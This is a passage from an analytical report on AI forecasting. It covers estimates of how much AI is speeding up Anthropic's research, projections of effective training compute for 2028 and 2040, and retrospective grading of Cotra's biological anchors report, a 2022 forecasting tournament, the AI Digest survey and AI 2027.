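The benchmark result is uncertain too. Different ways of analysing the scores give estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and including other developers' models reduces the estimate to 1.4x. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, which would exaggerate the recent gain, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. The tasks also have clear answers, so progress on less well-defined work could be slower.

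nostalgebraist's suggestion, that Anthropic is getting the benefits of reasoning training a year after OpenAI did, is harder to dismiss than it might seem. Ruling out faster growth in total training compute does not rule out a shift of compute towards reinforcement learning. METR saw data on how Anthropic divided its training compute and may have considered this, but readers of the public report can't tell. Hiring could also have contributed. dprkay points out that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned it, one as the biggest factor, and that another favoured a non-AI explanation that Anthropic redacted.

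Anthropic's earlier reports offer some support for METR. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in a private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of that version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the company's mid-July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. The private figures are only limited confirmation because they come from the same company and partly from the same kinds of data.

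### How much faster researchers would have to work

We can check whether AI helps individual researchers enough to explain the overall acceleration. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

Suppose training compute normally grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve sixfold, so effective compute grows 24-fold. Doubling the pace means fitting two years of growth into one, so effective compute must grow 24² = 576-fold in a year. If compute still grows fourfold, algorithms must supply the remaining 144-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms would then improve 2.8 times as fast as normal, which fits Cotra's estimate of 2.5 to 3.

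Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally and the supply of compute hasn't sped up, making algorithms improve 2.8 times as fast takes 2.8², or nearly eight, times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra estimates that 4–9 times as much is needed. She raises this to about 10 times today because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a similar figure of 12 times.

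Other estimates of how much AI helps researchers are much lower. In the spring, when Anthropic's staff were reporting about 4x, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cited an estimate of 1.6x by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Todd calculated that 1.6x would speed up AI progress by only about 1.2x. In July, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021–2024. He estimated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code was as good as before.

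On Cotra's assumptions, doubling researchers' productivity would make algorithms improve √2 times as fast and effective compute grow only 1.2 times as fast. So if AI really has sped up Anthropic's progress by 1.7x, either it has far more than doubled researchers' productivity or experiment compute matters less than Cotra assumes. Self-reports are weak evidence of such a large productivity gain, since an earlier METR study found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI sped them up. AI's true contribution may instead have been nearer the bottom of METR's range, which would fit the lower estimates without any change to the model.

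### Effective compute in 2028 and 2040

The forecasts below use the ranges from earlier sections. For late 2028, the high case for training compute is the 1.3 × 10^28 operations that Meta's Hyperion site could perform in 100 days. The low case is a tenth of that, which assumes the developer uses most of its chips for other work. The 2040 cases are the same as those for 2041, since one year makes little difference at this precision. Algorithms improve by 3x a year in the low cases and 10x in the high ones.

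Running research at twice the speed squares the yearly gain from algorithms, so 3x becomes 9x and 10x becomes 100x. Only algorithmic progress doubles in speed, so with the rates in Cotra's calculation, effective compute would grow about 1.6x as fast.

| Forecast | Training compute (FLOP) | Algorithmic gain since 2026 | Effective compute (FLOP, 2026 methods) | High ÷ low | Share of spread from algorithms |
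|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2028, no feedback | 1.3 × 10^27 to 1.3 × 10^28 | 9 to 100 | 1.2 × 10^28 to 1.3 × 10^30 | 110 | 51% |
| 2028, double speed | 1.3 × 10^27 to 1.3 × 10^28 | 81 to 10,000 | 1.1 × 10^29 to 1.3 × 10^32 | 1,200 | 68% |
| 2040, no feedback | 4 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^31 | 4.8 × 10^6 to 10^14 | 2 × 10^34 to 5 × 10^45 | 3 × 10^11 | 64% |
| 2040, double speed | 4 × 10^27 to 5 × 10^31 | 2 × 10^13 to 10^28 | 9 × 10^40 to 5 × 10^59 | 5 × 10^18 | 78% |

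(The last column measures the spread in orders of magnitude.)

Without feedback, compute and algorithms contribute about equally to the uncertainty in 2028, and algorithms contribute nearly two-thirds of it in 2040. At double speed, algorithms dominate in both years.

The largest uncertainty in 2028 may be whether the doubling happens. At a middle rate of 6x a year, two years of progress gives a 36-fold gain at normal speed and a 1,300-fold gain at double speed. The two differ by a factor of 36, which is larger than the range for either compute or algorithms. Converted to capability with the slope that Ho and colleagues estimated, that difference is worth about 13 months of progress at the rate up to 2025. By 2040 the doubling makes a difference of a factor of nearly 80 billion, so feedback is the largest source of spread then too.

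The low end of each range in the table combines low compute with slow algorithmic progress, and the high end combines high compute with fast progress. If compute and algorithmic progress were independent, these extremes would seldom coincide, and adding the uncertainties in the usual way would give a narrower range for 2028, a factor of 28 instead of 110. But a developer with more compute can run more experiments, so the extremes are more likely to coincide than independence implies, and the true range is probably between those two figures. For 2040, even assuming independence gives a factor of about 250 million, which is too wide to be of much use.

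The double-speed figures for 2040 are not credible as forecasts. An algorithmic gain of 10^28 would far exceed anything in the historical record, and the high rate probably counts some feedback twice, because the rumours of 10x a year date from a time when AI was already helping with research. It is also odd to assume that research speed would stay exactly doubled for fourteen years. Research would speed up much further if r is well above the threshold, while the gains would fade if r is below it, unless other inputs kept growing.

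### Whether feedback makes 2028 harder to forecast

Feedback makes capabilities harder to forecast even two years ahead. If Anthropic's progress stays at 1.3 times its earlier pace, two years will bring what used to take 2.6 years. At 3 times the earlier pace, they will bring six years' worth. Both figures assume no further acceleration.

Feedback also undermines the usual assumption that forecast errors follow a random walk with drift, in which an unusually good year doesn't change later growth rates. When AI does the research, a good year produces better AI researchers, which can make the next year better too. Errors in the growth rate can then compound within the near horizon, so the small errors that the formula gives for two-year forecasts may be too small for algorithms.

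Hardware forecasts should hold up much better, though feedback could change how developers use their chips. If AI systems can propose far more experiments than human researchers could, developers may use more compute for experiments and less for the final training run.

The training recipe would become less certain too. If two years of research produce what used to take four, the chance of no fundamental change in those two years falls from 75% to 56%.

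When forecasting what transformative AI would look like if it arrives by 2028, a forecaster should give strong feedback more weight than usual. Suppose there is a 30% chance that research continues at double speed, and that this would make arrival by 2028 three times as likely. If transformative AI does arrive by then, the chance that research was running at double speed rises to 56%. Algorithms and methods are therefore most likely to have departed from their past trends in the early arrivals that the near forecast describes.

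People could also interrupt the feedback. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. Even a forecaster who knew r exactly would have to guess whether developers or governments will slow the research.

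## Scoring earlier forecasts

A forecast can get the date of transformative AI wrong and still be right about most of its inputs. To grade one, we compare each input with what happened, work out how much each error changed the result, and set aside anything that can't be checked yet. Most of the forecasts that can be graded this way were made in 2020 or later, so we can learn a fair amount from them about the near horizon but very little about the distant one.

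### How the biological anchors report worked

Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020, and when a developer could afford that much. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, used six reference points from biology, the "anchors". Three assume a neural network that computes roughly as much per second as a human brain. The others start from the human genome, the computation in one human lifetime, and the computation in all of animal evolution. She put most weight on the neural network anchors, which use this formula:

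**training compute = operations per second of experience × seconds per learning step × number of learning steps**

The middle term, which Cotra called the effective horizon length, is roughly how long the model must act before feedback shows whether it did well. She assumed about 10^16 operations per second of experience, ten times her central estimate for the brain. Training with 10^15 learning steps then takes 10^31 operations if each step lasts a second, and about 3 × 10^38 if each lasts a year. Cotra's median estimates ran from about 10^31 to 10^38, depending on the horizon length, which she called her biggest source of uncertainty.

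Cotra then forecast changes in spending, the price of compute and algorithmic efficiency to estimate when developers could afford the required compute. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* summarises the result as a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. In 2022 she moved her own median from 2050 to 2040.

### Grading Cotra's inputs

| Input | Cotra's 2020 forecast | Outcome | Error |
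|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest training run by 2025 | $1 billion | About $400 million | 2.5 times too high |
| Operations per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10^17 | About 7 × 10^17 | 1.8 times too low |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3x a year | About 3x a year | 65 times too low after five years |

The $400 million is Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, which was probably the largest run of the period. Multiplying the first two rows gives a forecast of 4 × 10^26 operations for the largest run, while the actual figure was about 2.8 × 10^26. Cotra's errors on spending and price partly cancelled, so her implied forecast of physical compute five years ahead was within a factor of 1.5 of the outcome.

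Scott Alexander reached a similar conclusion in his February 2026 retrospective for Astral Codex Ten. He found that Cotra was close on spending and price but far off on algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year when she had expected 30%. He estimates that effective compute grew 10.7x a year, whereas Cotra had forecast 3.6x. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap. Longer training runs, which Cotra left out, contributed to the rest.

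The price of compute is harder to grade than the table suggests, because two ways of measuring it differ by more than Cotra's original error. In 2022 Cotra raised her figure for 2025 to 3.8 × 10^18 operations per dollar, because newer chips were two to three times as powerful, large companies paid two to three times less than the list price, and utilisation had risen from a third to about half. Measured against the rental price used in the table, her original forecast was good and the revised one was about five times too high. But *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) used an Epoch AI estimate by which compute was already cheaper in 2023 than Cotra's revised figure for 2025.

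Cotra also anticipated parts of the training recipe in her report. To show how a developer might automate customer service, she described pretraining a model on web text, fine-tuning it on transcripts and then applying reinforcement learning based on human ratings. She also suggested rewarding coding models when their code passed tests. OpenAI trained ChatGPT with a version of the first method two years later, and developers now use the second at scale. She offered both as illustrations and gave no dates, so she gets credit for foreseeing the direction but not the timing.

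### Why the algorithmic forecast was so low

Cotra relied mainly on Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet result of about 1.7x a year. She also had a summary of a 2013 study of six older fields, which suggested 1.3x to 1.9x a year.

She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Researchers could optimise directly for an image benchmark, but nobody had trained a transformative model, so gains would have to carry over from other tasks. Such a model might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. These reasons were sensible, but they moved her estimate in the wrong direction. On a logarithmic scale, lowering it from 1.7x to 1.3x a year accounts for about 30% of the gap between her forecast and 3x a year, and the other 70% was already present in the 1.7x estimate from the AlexNet data.

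Alexander attributes that part to the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and researchers had already found most of the large savings, while frontier models still had plenty of room to improve. Small image models would also benefit little from improvements that depend on scale.

The random-walk formula would not have predicted an error as large as Cotra's. With seven years of data and K at 0.2 in powers of ten, it gives a typical five-year error of a factor of about 4, and hers was a factor of 65. The formula measures the uncertainty in extending a trend, but Cotra had extended the trend of a different quantity, and more AlexNet data would not have corrected that. Over fifteen years, the same difference in rates would grow to a factor of 280,000.

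Cotra warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. nostalgebraist objected that she had therefore spent her time on the wrong things, because an elaborate model can depend on one or two rough guesses. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argued that the model was too confident because Cotra had entered single values rather than ranges for algorithmic progress and the rate at which compute gets cheaper. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance of transformative AI arriving as early as today's median forecast.

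### Was the method at fault?

Alexander thinks the method was basically sound and that one bad input threw off the result. His main evidence is John Crox's update of Davidson's compute-centric model, which shares much of its structure with Cotra's. With newer data, the model's date for full automation moved to about 2030.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because the faster growth rates alone moved the date only from about 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the shift came from Crox cutting the compute required for full automation from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 operations, based on a guess about how much AI research the models of 2024 could already do. Critics distrust this requirement more than any other part of the method.

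Yudkowsky objected that an unforeseeable change of methods would make the calculation irrelevant. Critics of Alexander's retrospective add a statistical objection. They say that multiplying five rough guesses works well if each is within a factor of about two, because the errors partly cancel and the product is typically off by a factor of about five, but that it fails if one guess concerns something nobody understands. They also argue that averaging several anchors doesn't help if the reasoning behind all of them has no connection to how AI works, and they cite the evolution anchor, in which nematode worms account for nearly all the computation.

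Alexander replies that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out. Keeping only the anchor he finds most plausible, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, would barely change the model's dates.

Training GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations in 2020. To show how much the choice of anchor matters, the table gives a rough estimate of how many years effective compute would need to grow from GPT-3's level to reach each end of Cotra's range, if the growth rate stayed constant.

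| Growth in effective compute | Years to 10^31 | Years to 10^38 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6x a year (forecast) | 14 | 27 | 13 |
| 10.7x a year (outcome so far) | 8 | 15 | 7 |

Faster growth roughly halves the error, in years, from choosing the wrong anchor, which supports Alexander's view that the growth rate mattered more. But even if growth never slows, the anchors still give forecasts that span seven years. Nobody can check the compute requirement until a transformative system exists, so Cotra's good record on physical compute is no evidence that her anchors were right.

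### The 2022 tournament on the same inputs

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its participants were 80 superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 experts on various global risks. Some of the tournament's questions were close enough to Cotra's inputs for Hadshar to compare the two.

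| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costliest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by the end of 2024 | About $400 million |
| Time for that spending to double | 2.5 years | 8.4 years | 1.1 to 2.4 years |
| Time for the price of compute to halve | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | About 2.5 years |
| Time for the compute needed to halve | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years | About 0.6 years |

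(The later estimate for spending growth is Epoch AI's 80% range from 2023.)

The superforecasters had two more years of data than Cotra and a shorter horizon, yet their spending forecast was much less accurate. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, would cost about $57 million at the price used in this report, more than they forecast for the largest run. If GPT-4.5 had finished training by the end of 2024, as its release two months later suggests, their forecast was too low by a factor of about eleven. Extending it to 2040 gives a largest run of about $130 million, less than GPT-4.5 cost, while Cotra's figures give about $64 billion.

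A companion analysis by Hadshar collects their written reasons for expecting spending to flatten. The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some forecasters noted that the largest runs had seemed stuck at around $10 million for several years. Others cited budget cuts at Meta and Google, or expected cheaper chips and better algorithms to reduce the need for spending. One team suggested that the recent spending had been "just researchers showing off". Another thought that a shortage of data would keep models small and that GPT-4 would "likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla". GPT-4 took about 35 times as much training compute as Chinchilla.

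The superforecasters predicted algorithmic progress more accurately than Cotra, but the comparison is rough. The tournament's questions on algorithms covered only image recognition, and Hadshar used the answers without Cotra's adjustment for harder tasks. None of the tournament's questions exactly matched an input to Cotra's model, and only 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each one.

When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because spending grew more slowly. The superforecasters were more sceptical than this result. In a survey after the tournament, their median chance of transformative AI by 2070 was 3.75%, though the survey defined it as economic growth of more than 15% in one year.

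### How accurate the tournament was

By 2025 the tournament's organisers knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports the probabilities participants had given to the AI outcomes that occurred.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
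| Score reached on MATH (contest mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (broad knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But both expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for carbon removal in 2024 was about 30 times the actual amount.

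Across all 38 questions, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat trend extrapolation either. These results are a reason to be wary of overriding a trend on intuition, but they are limited evidence about AI because many of the questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, and simple rules do well on both.

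### Forecasts one year ahead

The AI Digest, a site that explains AI progress, asked 421 people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI helped analyse the results.

| Measure | Value at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; human experts = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
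| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

(Starting values include OpenAI's o3 model where its scores were known. Some respondents answered before they saw those scores.)

Respondents were nearly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on one. That is a good record for a field in which scores can double within a year. Some who underestimated Cybench had expected companies to keep quiet about high scores, to avoid scrutiny of their models' hacking abilities.

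Revenue, which helps determine what developers can spend on compute, was the largest miss. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. By December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed growth of up to threefold, which would have given only $19 billion even from that higher base, but revenue grew about 4.8-fold.

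The AI Digest recruited these self-selected respondents mostly through its newsletter and social media. Although half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, the group underestimated revenue by almost half.

### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario published in April 2025, made predictions specific enough to score. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress on its quantitative measures had averaged about 65% of the scenario's pace. Results varied widely between inputs.

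Seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute, and those were mostly on pace. The possible exception was the size of the largest training run. *Checking in on AI-2027* quotes the scenario's prediction that a leading company would release a model trained with 10^27 operations by late 2025. The AI Futures Project thinks no company had made a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5 by then, which would make the prediction several times too high, but it stresses that outsiders know little about this. Companies obtained chips about as fast as the scenario predicted but apparently used fewer of them in a single run than it predicted.

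OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.

Assessments of the same forecast can differ. The AI 2027 scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, up from 72%. The AI Futures Project counted this as a clear miss because the best score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. *Checking in on AI-2027* reported a score of 80% for the same model, noted that a newer Claude model reached 82% in September, and called the prediction remarkably close. The two assessments probably used scores from tests that allowed different amounts of computation per problem.

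The speed-up that AI gives to AI research scored lowest, at 17%. One of the graders explained in a reply to Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was already helping when the scenario began. Nine months later, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's assessment of Anthropic that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Estimates of the speed-up are so uncertain that a new assessment of a single company reversed the result.

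### What the errors have in common

Forecasters have done best on the supply of physical compute. Cotra's forecast of the largest training run five years ahead was within a factor of 1.5, and *AI 2027* was mostly right about compute over several months. But a short horizon doesn't guarantee accuracy. Superforecasters in the tournament were off by about a factor of ten on spending only two years ahead. They expected a fast trend to flatten soon, while Cotra considered what companies could afford and what they would gain from spending more.

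Most of the large errors came from underestimating algorithmic progress, benchmark scores and revenue. *AI 2027* is the main exception, because it predicted faster progress than almost anyone. Adding a fixed upward correction to every new forecast would be a mistake, because forecasters learn from their errors. The one-year benchmark forecasts for 2025 came after two years of surprises, and their errors were smaller and more mixed in direction. They also covered a shorter horizon, so it is hard to tell how much of their accuracy came from that and how much from what forecasters had learned.

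All these grades come from one run of history, in which language models improved quickly and investors responded. Otherwise, spending, benchmark scores and revenue would probably all have been lower, and the superforecasters' predictions might now look good. Because one surprise can affect many results, the tournament's four AI results are easy to overcount. Multiplying the probabilities as if the results were independent favours the experts over the superforecasters by about 65 to 1. If the results all reflect the same underlying surprise, the average probabilities, 24.6% for the experts and 9.7% for the superforecasters, suggest a ratio closer to 2.5 to 1.

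Near-term accuracy has also been little help so far in deciding whom to trust on distant questions. In the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100. In the survey for 2025, Epoch AI found no significant difference in accuracy between people who expected machines to outperform all human workers by 2030 and those who expected it later. The tournament's next questions resolve in 2030, eight years after participants answered them, and no AI forecast in this record has yet been tested over such a long period.
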